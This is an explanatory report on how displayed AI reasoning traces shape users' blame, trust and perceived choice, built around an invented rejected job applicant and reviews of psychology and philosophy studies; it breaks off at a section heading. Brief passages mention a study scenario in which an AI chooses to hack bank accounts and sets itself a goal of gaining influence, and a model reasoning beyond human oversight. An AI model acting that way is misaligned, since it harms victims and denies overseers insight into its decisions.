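# Visible reasoning traces and how users assign blame for AI decisions

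## What users see when an AI shows its reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text, which researchers call a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Chat products often show users some version of this text, such as a line about what the system is "considering" or a panel that expands to show a page of working. The text reads much like a person deliberating.

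That resemblance may matter when something goes wrong. If a hiring tool rejects a good applicant and the recruiter has read its reasoning for and against an interview, the recruiter may come to see the tool as having made a choice. Blame might then shift to the tool from the recruiter or the companies behind the tool. The recruiter might also trust the next recommendation more or less, and be quicker or slower to overrule it. Researchers have tested some of these steps with real reasoning traces and others only with older kinds of AI explanation. Some steps are supported only by argument.

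### Why models write before they answer

A language model produces text one token (a small unit of text) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. A model that answers immediately has no written working to draw on. A reasoning model first generates tokens that restate the problem, try an approach or check a result, so its answer depends on those tokens as well as the question. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026), a critique of showing this text to users, describes the text's practical purpose as extra computational space. This space makes answers more accurate, helps with badly worded prompts, and makes the output easier to steer and moderate.

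Anthropic's programmers' guide *Thinking* includes a small example in which a model finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model divides 1071 by 462 (remainder 147), then 462 by 147 (remainder 21), then 147 by 21 (remainder 0), so the answer is 21. It writes down each remainder before using it in the next line.

Developers train models to reason. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that scored well. Models trained this way learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company also says reasoning improves safety by helping models follow its policies and resist users who try to get around them.

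A model's reasoning can be far longer than its answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens for the reasoning. In the guide's sample record, reasoning took up 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens, leaving 162 for the answer. So any reasoning that a user can read at a glance is probably a selection from the full trace. Even a complete trace may not accurately show how the model produced its answer.

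### What can appear under the word "thinking"

The raw trace is the intermediate text itself. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* includes a dull, task-specific example from a query about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The trace begins with what the user wants, followed by a statement that the model needs tomorrow's date before it can call the weather function.

A reasoning summary is a shortened or rewritten version of the trace. In OpenAI's sample, the request is for the capital of France and the answer is six words long. The summary, headed "Answering a simple question", has four first-person sentences. They cover keeping the answer brief, possibly adding "just a hint of that charm" about Parisian art and culture, and deciding to answer directly.

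Some products display only a status label. Lack and colleagues list "reflecting", "planning", "analysing" and "evaluating" as examples. These labels contain no information about the specific case, but they describe the machine with verbs that people normally use for minds.

A statement of aims describes what the system is trying to be or do for the user, without giving steps towards an answer. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on such statements. Participants brought a chatbot a habit they wanted to change and a recent situation that had upset them. In two of the three conditions, a pane appeared for five seconds before the advice, with text such as "I aim to provide the user with expert guidance". The researchers generated the advice from the same prompt in every condition, so only the "thinking" differed. Cox and colleagues say that commercial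 chatbots increasingly display statements like these, which the researchers distinguish from reasoning traces. Real chatbots can mix the two. For example, much of OpenAI's summary about Paris consists of aims.

A post-hoc explanation is a reason that a person or system gives after a decision. For example, in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), DeepSeek R1 answered exam questions and DeepSeek V3 wrote arguments that the answers were right. A post-hoc explanation could match a reasoning summary word for word, but a summariser works from the trace, while an explainer needs only the answer. Users cannot tell from the screen which of these sources the text came from.

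Finally, stated alternatives are the options that an AI says it considered and did not take. They are a kind of content more than a format, so they can appear in a trace, a summary or a post-hoc explanation. They also differ from a list of pros and cons, such as the explanation Palod and colleagues tested, which argued both for and against the AI's answer. An argument against an answer need not name another option.

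### What current products show

What a person sees depends first on whether they are using the developer's own app or another company's product built on the same model. Such products reach the model through an API, the interface by which one company's software calls another's. The company that puts the product to use is the deployer; the company that built the model is the developer. The four developers' guides, with Google's *Gemini thinking* as the fourth, describe these API settings:

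| Developer | Reasoning text by default | What a programmer can switch on | Raw trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (guide to GPT-5.5) | None | A summary | Withheld |
| Anthropic | None on the newest models; a summary on Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | A summary, or short progress updates between steps | Withheld |
| Google | None | A summary, sometimes with images | Withheld |
| DeepSeek (V4 models) | The full trace, beside the answer | Already on; a programmer can turn thinking off | Returned |

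So with three of these four, a deployer who keeps the default settings will show its users no reasoning. The deployer's design decisions largely determine whether a recruiter sees any reasoning, and the deployer is also one of the parties a rejected applicant might blame.

Anthropic has moved from showing Claude's full reasoning to summarising it or, by default, leaving it out. When it introduced extended thinking, Anthropic made the raw text visible and listed trust as the first benefit, because people could more easily understand and check the answers. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking and the Claude 4 models returned a summary. A different model writes the summary. The newest models return an empty field unless the programmer requests a summary. Anthropic says it summarises to prevent misuse, and that the main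 benefit of omitting the summary is that the answer starts sooner. Several recent Claude models may also refuse, if asked, to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

In the Claude app, users see a "Thinking" indicator with a timer, and above the answer a section they can expand to read a summary of the reasoning. Sometimes safety systems flag something in the text, and it breaks off with a notice that the rest is unavailable. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* says that reading this section can be valuable for verifying how Claude reached its conclusion. This overstates how much users can verify from a summary, particularly one that may stop partway.

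OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains how to choose a thinking level, from Instant up to Extra High and Pro, but does not describe the reasoning text that appears. Palod and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all show users what seem to be summaries. There may also be less reasoning in readable text to summarise in future. Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does more of its thinking beyond human oversight than earlier models did.

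### One rejection, three displays

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A company's recruiter uses an AI assistant to screen forty applications for a payroll clerk job. One applicant, Novak, has six years of payroll experience followed by a fourteen-month gap. The assistant recommends rejecting her, and the recruiter follows the recommendation. It later turns out that Novak spent the gap caring for a sick parent, kept her certification up to date, and was better qualified than the person the company hired.

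In the barest version, the recruiter sees only this:

> Recommendation: do not advance this applicant.

With a reasoning summary, the recruiter sees this:

When an AI screens a job application, the user might see a trace headed "Reviewing work history" that reads, "I compared the application with the job requirements. The applicant has six years of payroll experience but none in the past fourteen months, and the role requires recent experience." The AI then recommends not advancing the applicant.

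And with a raw trace that names an alternative and rejects it:

> The role requires recent payroll experience. Novak has six years, then a fourteen-month gap. There could be an ordinary reason, but the application doesn't give one. I could put her forward for a phone interview so the recruiter can ask. But there are forty applicants and several have no gap, so I'll reject her.
>
> Recommendation: do not advance this applicant.

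The applicant, the recommendation and the harm are the same in each display. Only the last display includes an alternative, the phone interview. Seeing it may encourage perceived choice, the belief that a system selected one option when it could have selected another.

The trace is also longer and more conversational than the other versions, and it shows that the assistant's text had already raised the possibility of an innocent explanation. It gives the recruiter something to act on too, because it mentions a phone call the recruiter could make. If people blamed the assistant more after seeing the trace than after seeing the bare recommendation, any of these differences might be the reason. To isolate the effect of mentioning the phone interview, an experimenter would need a second trace with the same length, tone and facts about the gap that leaves the interview out.

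### Blame, trust, reliance and override

Blame is a moral judgment against a particular party for its part in a harm. It is separate from legal liability, which courts decide. In Novak's case, people could blame the assistant, the recruiter (the user), the employer (the deployer) or the company that built the model (the developer). Researchers can measure blame by asking people to rate how much each party deserves, for example from 1 (none) to 7 (a great deal).

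When participants rate each party's blame on a separate scale, they can blame the assistant more without blaming the recruiter less. If they have to divide 100 points among the four parties, any points the assistant gains must come from the others. A finding that blame "shifted" from people to the machine therefore means little unless the reader knows which format the researchers used.

Trust is what people say they believe about a system, and reliance is whether they act on its output. Trust is measured with rating scales. Palod and colleagues asked participants for a trust rating after every problem and an overall one at the end. Measuring reliance requires a record of behaviour, and the simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of recommendations that a person accepts. Trust and reliance can differ. For example, a recruiter with one afternoon to review forty applications might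 rate the assistant 2 out of 7 and still accept everything it recommends.

Agreement is also an imperfect measure of reliance, because a recruiter who would have rejected Novak anyway agrees with the assistant without relying on it. Some researchers therefore ask for the person's own judgment first, show them the AI's, then ask again. One common score, weight on advice, divides the distance a person moved by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. A recruiter who gives Novak 70 out of 100, sees the assistant's 40 and settles on 55 has a weight of one half. The score doesn't measure whether the recruiter was right to move.

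Bets on correctness get closer to that. Palod and colleagues showed each participant eight exam problems with an AI's answers, four right and four wrong, and asked which answers were correct. The participants were high school graduates who knew enough to follow an explanation but not, the researchers intended, to solve the problems. Each correct judgment earned 25 cents on top of a base payment of three dollars, so that people had a reason to engage with what they read. The study then computes a rate of false trust:

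false trust = wrong answers that the person judged correct ÷ all answers that the person judged correct

If a participant accepts five of the eight answers and two of those five are wrong, their false trust is 40 percent. They judged the three good answers they accepted and the two bad ones they rejected correctly, so their accuracy is five out of eight. Both figures are needed because a person can keep false trust low by accepting almost nothing. Despite its name, the measure is somewhere between trust and reliance, since participants bet a little money on their judgment but did not have to use the answer for anything.

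An override is a person's decision to reject or reverse the AI's recommendation. Experimenters measure overrides as a share of all recommendations. Calling Novak in against the assistant's recommendation would have been a good override, while rejecting a sound recommendation because the trace sounded hesitant would be a bad one. The raw override rate combines both kinds, so it becomes informative when experimenters split it by whether the recommendation was good.

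### Onlookers and users

Participants in most experiments on blame read a short story about a case and judge it without having used the system, while participants in most experiments on trust are using one. It is therefore risky to combine the two sets of results into a single account of how visible reasoning affects people.

An onlooker who reads about Novak learns the outcome along with the reasoning, so the line about the phone interview immediately looks damning. The recruiter would have seen it before anything had gone wrong, as one of forty lines, and only if they opened the panel. An experimenter can show an onlooker the whole trace, but users of the Claude app have to click to see the reasoning.

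Unlike the onlooker, the recruiter also has a stake in who gets blamed. The recruiter accepted the recommendation and may escape some blame if the assistant is held responsible, which is easier to argue when the trace makes the assistant appear to decide for itself. Embarrassment could have the opposite effect, leading the recruiter to blame themselves for having read about the phone interview and done nothing. The recruiter also has a history with the tool, and months of good recommendations could make this one seem like a fluke or feel like a betrayal. A story of a few paragraphs seldom includes that history, and a 25-cent bonus does not recreate the loss.

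Novak is in neither group. She suffered the harm without using the system, and unless the employer shows her the trace, she will judge the decision from a rejection email.

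## What makes an AI seem to be making a choice

A recruiter who reads the line about the phone interview could conclude that the assistant chose to reject Novak. Whether people draw that conclusion depends partly on what they expect of anything they think makes choices. Psychologists were studying those expectations before reasoning models existed.

### What people require of a chooser

Some scholars have held that ordinary people think of free will as a soul, or as a will that stands outside cause and effect. If so, few people would think a machine could choose, whatever appeared on its screen. The psychologists Andrew Monroe, Kyle Dillon and Bertram Malle tested this idea in 2014 with two online experiments, in which participants read about an agent and judged it as onlookers.

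The first experiment had 197 participants, according to a news release from Brown University. Each read about one agent: a normal human, an "akratic" human whose thoughts could not control his actions, a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body, an artificial intelligence in a human body, or an advanced robot. The agent broke rules in seven ways, of varying seriousness, and participants rated how much blame it deserved for each. They then answered questions about its capacities, such as whether it could choose or form intentions, and whether it had a soul.

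Participants generally said that both humans had a soul but that only the normal one had free will. They said the cyborg had free will but mostly denied that it had a soul. They blamed the normal human and the cyborg most, and the akratic human and the robot least. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, report that the robot's blame rating was still close to the middle of the scale, and that the AI in a human body ranked third of the five for blame.

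In the second experiment, 124 new participants judged four agents: a normal human with a soul and choice, an akratic human with a soul but no choice, a cyborg with choice but no soul, and a robot with neither. Although 68 percent of these participants said they believed in souls, whether an agent had one again made little difference to their judgments. Across the experiments, the best predictors of how much free will and blame participants assigned to an agent were its ability to choose intentionally and its freedom from control by others.

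Monroe reports in In-Mind's *Free will without metaphysics* that ratings of an agent's capacity for choice accounted for 41 percent of the variation in free will ratings and 52 percent of the variation in blame. Souls and similar qualities accounted for 7 percent of the variation in free will ratings and none of the variation in blame. Monroe compares these figures with SAT scores, which account for 30 percent of the variation in American students' first-year college grades.

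Those relationships are strong, but they don't show whether seeing a choice leads people to assign blame or the reverse. In the first experiment, participants assigned blame before they rated the agent's capacities, so some may have decided that the agent was guilty and then credited it with a choice to fit that judgment. The agents also differed in many ways besides choice. For example, a cyborg with a human brain is mostly a person, and participants may have treated it as one.

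A follow-up dealt with both problems by changing only whether a person had a choice. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016), in *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, showed 191 university students a video of a game in which one player ended up with ten dollars of her partner's money. Either she decided how much to take or a die roll decided for her. The students blamed her far more when she had decided, and which version they saw accounted for about 27 percent of the variation in blame. Before the video, half of the students had read and rewritten statements that brains and genes determine all behaviour. This lowered their belief in their own free will but had no reliable effect on how much they blamed her.

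The same researchers also approached 275 people on a Rhode Island beach. Most of them read a short argument against free will, such as one about a supercomputer that predicts the future, and then a story about someone behaving badly. Whichever argument they had read, most said it was "certainly correct" that the wrongdoer could choose, as did 92 percent overall. People seem to set general theories aside and judge whether the particular agent can choose. If they judge machines the same way, a notice that "AI does not really make decisions" may do little to offset a trace that shows a particular assistant weighing up a particular phone call. That is a guess, since every agent in the 2016 studies was human.

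Consciousness may matter more than a soul when people judge whether an agent is making a choice. Shepherd (2014), in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, described agents that behaved identically and differed only in whether they were conscious. Most participants attributed free will to the conscious agents and denied it to the others. So people who think a machine isn't conscious might deny that it chooses freely, even if it meets the requirements of intention and independence.

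### How much agency people grant to AI systems

Ladak and colleagues asked about real products, whereas the 2014 experiments used invented agents. Their 975 participants matched the US population by age, sex and ethnicity, and each rated 13 entities from a pool of 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, an ant, a toddler and a corporation. For each entity, participants saw a name, a picture and a two-sentence description that did not mention visible reasoning.

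Agency here meant the average of two ratings from 0 to 100, one for an entity's capacity to plan and work towards goals and one for its capacity for self-control. The AI systems scored from 21.85 for Jennie, a robotic puppy, to 39.42 for Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. A rock scored 4.01 and an adult human 93.72. The AI systems scored lower on a separate scale for experience, meaning the capacity for pain and pleasure, from 4.86 for the Roomba vacuum cleaner to 16.87 for Jennie.

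By these numbers, people think AI systems have a modest ability to plan and almost no feelings. If Shepherd is right about consciousness, this makes people less likely to see the systems as free. The low ratings also leave a lot of room for a display of reasoning to raise them.

Two findings suggest that a visible reasoning trace could make an AI seem to have more agency. Participants gave slightly more agency to AgentGPT, which was described as breaking instructions into subtasks, than to ChatGPT, which was described as reading and responding to text. However, the products also had different names and pictures, which may explain the difference. Ladak and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing three short prompts and its replies, which showed no reasoning. A test of reasoning traces would therefore need a comparison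 group that reads a similar amount of other text.

The agency scale is still a weak guide to perceived choice. Every AI system scored clearly below an ant, and one of them, Cicero, scored about the same as a human toddler. This puts the toddler below the ant too, but few people would say that an ant makes choices and a toddler doesn't. The scale measures planning and self-control, and a toddler has little of either but can still refuse dinner.

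### Does giving reasons imply having alternatives?

Philosophers have a more direct argument that anything with reasons must also have options. The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets three conditions for free will, which he applies equally to humans, animals and machines:

- Intentional agency: the system acts towards goals, using states that work like beliefs and desires.
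- Alternative possibilities: more than one course of action is open to it.
- Causal control: its beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does.

List argues that any explanation by reasons presupposes the condition about alternatives. To explain why someone voted for a party, a political scientist assumes that the voter could have picked among several parties, compared them against some goal, and picked one on that basis. If there were only one party, the voter's preferences could not explain the vote. List adds that when people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. "Why did the assistant reject Novak?" normally means "Why did it reject her instead of calling her in?"

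In Novak's case, all three displays let the reader see that advancing her was an option. The bare recommendation, "do not advance this applicant", implies it, and the reasoning summary gives a reason for rejecting her rather than advancing her, though it doesn't mention the phone interview. A trace that mentions the interview adds a third option and some detail to the two options the reader could already see, so its effect on perceived choice could be smaller than it looks.

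Some philosophers deny that free will requires alternatives. The usual example is Martin Luther, who supposedly told his accusers he could "do no other." Most people think he acted freely. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by giving up his values, which he was unwilling to do. On this reading, an agent can be entirely predictable and still have a choice.

A more obvious objection is that software is deterministic, so only one thing can happen next given the exact state of the machine. List answers that this depends on the level of description. There may be only one next step at the level of logic gates, but a description of what the assistant has read and is trying to do fits many different states of the gates, and these need not all lead to the same recommendation. Given only that coarser description, more than one recommendation is possible. List thinks this coarser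 level is the one that matters for free will, in brains as well as computers.

Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, goes further and concludes that some existing kinds of AI agent have what he calls functional free will. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he applied the same three conditions to two agents built on language models: Voyager, which plays Minecraft, and an imaginary killer drone. Agents of this type have memory and planning components and set their own goals, which makes them rather different from a tool that sorts job applications. List makes no claim about whether any current system qualifies, and he rejects the label "functional" because it suggests a lesser kind of free will.

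### Text that lists options

On List's account, the line about the phone interview does not show that the assistant had a real alternative. His example of a chess computer shows why. A simple chess program goes through every legal move, scores each one and plays the best. This covers the options far more thoroughly than a trace that mentions one phone interview. Yet List would not say the program has free will, because we can explain it just as well as a mechanism that turns one board position into the next. He says the same about thermostats. Adding a screen that reads "I could turn the heating on, but 21 degrees is warm enough" to a thermostat would not change how it works.

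A system also does not need to state its options in order to have them. List allows the weighing of options to be anything from slow deliberation to quick instinct. An assistant that returned only "do not advance" could meet his conditions if treating it as a chooser explained its behaviour much better than treating it as a mechanism.

Martela may give more weight to visible deliberation. In ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, a journalist paraphrases him as saying that internal mechanisms such as deliberation and foresight provide several real options. If so, a trace could be evidence of such a mechanism, but only if the deliberation it shows actually produced the answer.

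List's condition about causal control suggests how to check whether a reason in the trace affected the decision. A state controls an action if the action would not have happened without the state, and would still happen with it in similar circumstances. In the trace, the assistant's text dismisses the interview because there are forty applicants and several have no gap. An experimenter could change the forty applicants to four, all with gaps, and run the assistant again. If it now recommended an interview, and did the same for other applicants like Novak, the reason would seem to have affected the decision. If it still rejected her, the sentence about the interview would have played no part. A recruiter looking at one trace cannot run this test.

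The source of the text also matters, because only the words of a raw trace can have influenced the answer. An explanation written after the decision can include an alternative that never came up beforehand.

The assistant might also give different recommendations if run repeatedly on the same application, because language models usually pick each token with some randomness. This would show that another output was possible, but only in the way that another roll of a die is possible. The students in the 2016 experiment blamed a thief much less when a die roll had determined the decision. People seem to perceive a choice only when the agent could have taken an alternative for a reason.

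These are philosophers' standards, and users may apply looser or stricter ones. List notes that public opinion research suggests people generally don't think AI has free will, and that the common-sense picture of a free choice is a fork in the road. A trace that states alternatives shows readers such a fork, but whether seeing it changes their minds is an empirical question.

### What "thinking" displays change

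The closest experiments measure impressions other than whether an AI seems to be making a choice. Cox and colleagues tested a chatbot that could display its aims before giving advice, with 234 participants in the United States. The participants used the chatbot themselves, unlike the onlookers in the blame experiments. Seventy-seven saw emotionally supportive "thinking", with aims such as making the user feel safe, 80 saw text that stressed expert knowledge, and the other 77 saw no thinking.

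The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write one or two sentences about the chatbot's values and intentions, which they showed instead of a real trace. They told GPT-4o to leave out the content of the reply. The advice came from the same prompt in every group, so the design isolates the effect of presentation quite well.

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot on scales from 0 to 100 for empathy and from 1 to 7 for the other impressions. The averages were:

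| Rating | Supportive thinking | Expert thinking | No thinking | Reliable differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 49.10 | 39.17 | 35.21 | Supportive above both others |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 65.36 | 71.62 | 61.72 | Expert above none |
| Perceived empathy, overall (0–100) | 55.61 | 52.15 | 45.81 | Supportive above none |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 | Supportive above none |
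| Competence (1–7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 | None |
| Respect (1–7) | 5.51 | 5.49 | 5.26 | None |
| Wish to use it again (1–7) | 4.36 | 4.24 | 3.79 | None |

A couple of sentences of scripted text changed how caring the chatbot seemed by up to 14 points out of 100. The evidence on competence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Cox and colleagues say participants saw the expert version as competent, and many used similar words in their written comments, but competence ratings did not differ reliably between groups.

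The group that saw no thinking also did not see the five-second pane and its animation, so comparing it with the other groups mixes the effect of the words with the effect of the wait. Several participants took the wait as a sign of effort, and one was irritated by it. The two groups that saw thinking had the same pane and wait, so comparing them isolates the effect of the words. Only their ratings of emotional responsiveness differed reliably.

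Some of the written comments come closer to describing the chatbot as an agent that makes choices. One participant in the supportive group felt that the chatbot "was deliberating my circumstances", and another said the pause made the conversation feel "more real and human". The expert group more often compared the chatbot to a search engine or a textbook. People rated the expert version higher for understanding and trust than a chatbot without thinking, but many of them described it as an object, which couldn't have decided to recommend something else.

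Other studies of thinking cues also don't measure whether users think an AI made a choice. Göldi and Rietsche (2024), in *Chatbot Agents Displaying Non-factive Reasoning Enhance Expectation Confirmation*, ran three studies with 280 people in total. "Non-factive" reasoning presents a thought as a belief, which may be false, rather than as knowledge. As Cox and colleagues describe it, the chatbot showed a brain icon with statements beginning "I believe that the user stated". The display strengthened users' sense that the chatbot had behaved as they expected. Göldi and Rietsche see such displays as letting people read the agent's mind in a "semi-literal sense". Users could feel that the chatbot met their expectations whether they thought it had several options or only one.

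Cox and colleagues also describe an experiment by Schmidmaier and colleagues, who replaced the typing indicator in a mental health chatbot with short "inner reflections" such as "That makes me sad". Users found the chatbot more empathetic. The reflections expressed feelings, not steps towards a decision, so the result fits the pattern for supportive thinking but does not show that the pattern holds for reasoning.

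One study that Cox and colleagues cite used material much closer to a trace. Pang and colleagues let people inspect and edit a model's chain of reasoning while working on decisions. The participants felt more in control. Being able to alter the reasoning may have made the system seem more like an instrument. Visible reasoning could strengthen users' sense that they made the choice and weaken their impression that the machine made it.

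### Seeming like a thinker and seeming worth obeying

Lack and colleagues argue that people who come to see an AI as a thinking agent will not necessarily defer to it. They describe anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human qualities in things, as "a vehicle, not a driver of deference".

Lack and colleagues start from the wording of traces. People use phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" to describe their own thinking, so these phrases encourage users to describe the system as thinking too. Handing over a difficult judgment only makes sense if the recipient seems capable of judging, and human-like cues make the AI seem capable. But that alone isn't a reason to rely on it. All adults can think, yet most of us would not let most of them work out the dose of a drug. People defer when they also believe that the other party is likely to judge better than they would. Lack and colleagues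 call this epistemic authority.

For AI, they trace that belief to other sources. People have long regarded machines as precise and objective, and researchers and the press have reported for years that AI outperforms doctors. A confident tone also strengthens the belief. A system with this reputation and apparently human reasoning can look like an expert who never makes arithmetic mistakes.

Human-like cues may also lead people to overestimate the range of tasks an AI can do well. A person who reasons well about one thing can often reason well about related things, and people who see an AI as a reasoner may expect the same of it. A recruiter who reads a sensible paragraph about Novak's payroll experience might assume that the assistant is equally good at judging why someone left work for fourteen months. Lack and colleagues call this the fallacy of composition, in which people mistake good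 performance on one task for general competence.

Lack and colleagues report no new experiment, and in their abstract they call the evidence about these misconceptions anecdotal. They also say first that people don't usually treat calculators as authorities in the relevant sense, and later that many people regularly grant them epistemic authority. If the later statement is right, people can defer to a device that doesn't resemble a thinker, so human-like cues aren't necessary for deference. Lack and colleagues could reply that arithmetic is an easy case and that their argument concerns complex judgments. They would then need to explain where complex judgments begin, because sorting forty applications by years of experience looks a lot like arithmetic.

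The results from Cox and colleagues loosely fit the argument. Text about expertise raised the rating for understanding and trust above that of the group shown no thinking, while warm text did not reliably do so. But the rating measures beliefs about the chatbot, and the study did not record whether anyone followed its advice. A proper test would vary human-like phrasing and signs of expertise separately, then record how often people went along with the AI. The two are hard to separate in real traces because a long, orderly page of working makes a system look like both a thinker and an expert.

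The distinction is still useful in Novak's case, because a recruiter could believe both that the assistant chose to reject her and that it chose stupidly. That recruiter might blame the assistant and be quicker to overrule it next time.

### The missing experiment

A brief search found no experiment that varied a real reasoning trace, or the alternatives stated in it, and measured whether people thought the AI could have acted differently, though some recent studies of perceived agency come close.

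*A Life of Its Own* (2026) examines AI companions that act on their own initiative, for example by sending greetings or keeping a diary. Users saw autonomy where the system's settings left a decision open. One user regarded what the agent did within a routine as the agent's choice, even though she had set up the routine herself. This suggests that people look for choice in what their instructions leave undecided. A recruiter who told the assistant to reject anyone with an employment gap might see no choice in Novak's rejection, while one who asked it to "find the best candidates" might see a lot. In both cases, the recruiter's view would depend more on the instruction than on the trace.

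In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), participants chatted for a month with a companion called Day. In an interview afterwards, the researchers explained in stages how Day worked, to see how this changed participants' views of who had been steering the conversation. Participants learned about strategies that programmers had built in, which is different from reading text that the model produced on its way to an answer.

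A third approach is to describe the choice outright. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment with three versions of a bank hacking. In the first, a user tells an AI to make money by hacking accounts. In the second, the user asks only for money, and the AI chooses to hack. In the third, the AI also sets the goal, because it has concluded that money would increase its influence. Participants judged the AI's and the user's roles in causing the harm. The experiment varies how much the AI decides, whereas a trace in a real product changes only what people can read about a decision.

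Ratings of a chatbot's warmth, empathy and competence do not measure whether people believe it made a choice. Cox and colleagues asked participants whether the chatbot sympathised with them, understood their goals and was capable. Someone could agree strongly with every item and still think the chatbot could only have given that one reply.

Other results show that these qualities don't always occur together. Jennie, the robotic puppy, scored highest of the 14 AI systems for experience and lowest for agency. AlphaZero plays chess better than any human, but its agency score was below 40. The akratic human in the 2014 study presumably had ordinary feelings, and participants still said that he lacked free will. Warmth and empathy seem closer to experience than to agency, so a display that makes an AI seem warmer or more empathetic may not change how much it seems to be making a choice.

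A direct measure of perceived choice would not be hard to write. In their fourth study, Monroe and colleagues asked 282 people to read about an assault by someone whose will was impaired to varying degrees, and to rate whether he had "the capacity for choice" on a scale from 1 to 7. The answers explained most of the link between the impairment and blame. For an AI, researchers would also need to ask about the particular occasion, because people might believe that an assistant can choose in general but had no choice about Novak. They could ask, "Could the assistant have recommended something else?" They would need to ask both people using the system and onlookers who already know that the rejection was a mistake.

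Visible traces might not always make an AI seem more like it is making a choice. To judge this, people look for freedom from others' control as well as intention, and traces often show the controls. If the assistant's trace had included the line "company policy is to reject gaps of more than twelve months", the recruiter would have seen more of its reasoning but would probably have thought it had less of a choice, because the policy was the employer's.

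## How perceived choice and autonomy affect blame

Someone who reads the raw trace and concludes that the assistant chose to reject Novak may still not blame it much. A dentist who drills into a tooth chooses to hurt the patient, but few patients object. Blame also depends on why the agent acted, whether it could have foreseen the harm, and whose job it was to prevent it. A trace can contain clues about all of these, including some about the recruiter.

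### The path model of blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, arranged these questions into what they call the path model:

1. A person notices an event that breaks a norm.
2. The person decides whether an agent caused it. If no agent did, the person may feel angry or sad but has nobody to blame.
3. The person judges whether the agent caused it intentionally.
4. The path then splits. If the agent acted intentionally, the person weighs its reasons, and blame ranges from minimal for a good reason to maximal for a bad one. If it acted unintentionally, the person asks whether it had a duty to prevent the event and whether it had the capacity to, which means both foreseeing the event and being able to stop it.

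People can skip steps when judging blame if the event makes the answer obvious. For example, people who hear about a school shooting don't need to ask whether it was intentional. *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021) reports that people can make a blame judgment in about 1.6 seconds.

Malle and his colleagues tested this order by letting participants ask questions about bad events. Participants mostly asked about causes first, then about intention once they knew an agent was involved, and then about reasons once they knew the act was intentional. The order held in a second test, which gave people two seconds to accept or refuse each piece of information. Both tests came from the theorists' own laboratory. Malle and his colleagues also say that direct evidence about duty is sparse, because most studies use stories in which the duty is obvious.

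Spellman replied in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* that the process may run in both directions and repeat. If so, an onlooker who already blames the assistant might read its trace less charitably, and it would be hard to tell whether the line about the phone interview led to the blame or seemed worse because of it.

### Novak's rejection on both branches

The norm in Novak's case is that an employer should give a qualified applicant a fair hearing. The assistant recommended the rejection and the recruiter carried it out, so both could have caused the breach. Under the path model, an agent is open to blame only if it can understand norms and adjust its behaviour to them. Someone who thinks no software can do this won't blame the assistant, whatever its trace contains.

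For everyone else, whether the event seems intentional or accidental depends on how they describe it. "Rejecting Novak without calling her" looks intentional, at least to someone who reads the trace as a decision, while "losing the best applicant" looks like an accident. The trace makes the first description easier to think of because it mentions the call and then rules it out.

On the intentional branch, the reason in the raw trace is that there are forty applicants and several have no gap, which some people will find sensible and others lazy. The reason in the reasoning summary is more respectable, that the role requires recent experience. So a company that replaced the trace with the summary might reduce the blame on its assistant without changing any decision. People who see only the recommendation have to guess at the reason.

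If users see the mistake as unintentional, the trace gives them evidence that the assistant had the capacity to prevent it. The sentence "There could be an ordinary reason" suggests that the assistant could have foreseen the mistake, and the phone interview was a way to avoid it. Malle and colleagues describe a similar effect in a study of blame for a person, where participants blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the researchers drew attention to a precaution, putting on seat belts. This is probably the closest human parallel to a stated alternative in a trace.

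The trace contains less about duty, but it includes a line that the recruiter could ask Novak about the gap. A recruiter who saw that line had a warning, an easy remedy, and a job that includes checking applications. Under the path model, that line could therefore raise blame for both the assistant and the recruiter. If the recruiter never opened the panel, an onlooker would have to decide whether the recruiter should have.

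*Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?* (Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of the path model on a machine. Its 2,647 participants played investigators of a crash in which either a self-driving car or a human taxi driver hit another car and injured its driver. When participants knew little about the cause, they blamed the self-driving car slightly more (64.0 out of 100) than the taxi driver (59.8). They then read five facts, such as whether the car or taxi driver had meant to crash and whether they had tried to avoid it. Average blame rose to 72.9, and the difference between the self-driving car and the taxi driver disappeared.

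Evidence of intention raised blame by about 12 points for the driver and 6 for the car. The researchers consider this difference negligible, but it suggests that a trace that makes an AI's action look deliberate may raise blame less than the same evidence about a person would. The participants were also told whether the crash was intentional, whereas someone reading a trace has to infer it.

In one result that contradicted the model, participants blamed agents with poor driving skills 4.6 points more than skilled ones, although a less capable agent should have a better excuse. Stojilović and colleagues suspect that participants took the description to be about general skill, not the chance of preventing this crash. If so, clumsy reasoning in a trace might not reduce the blame users assign to an assistant either.

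### Making a machine seem more like an agent

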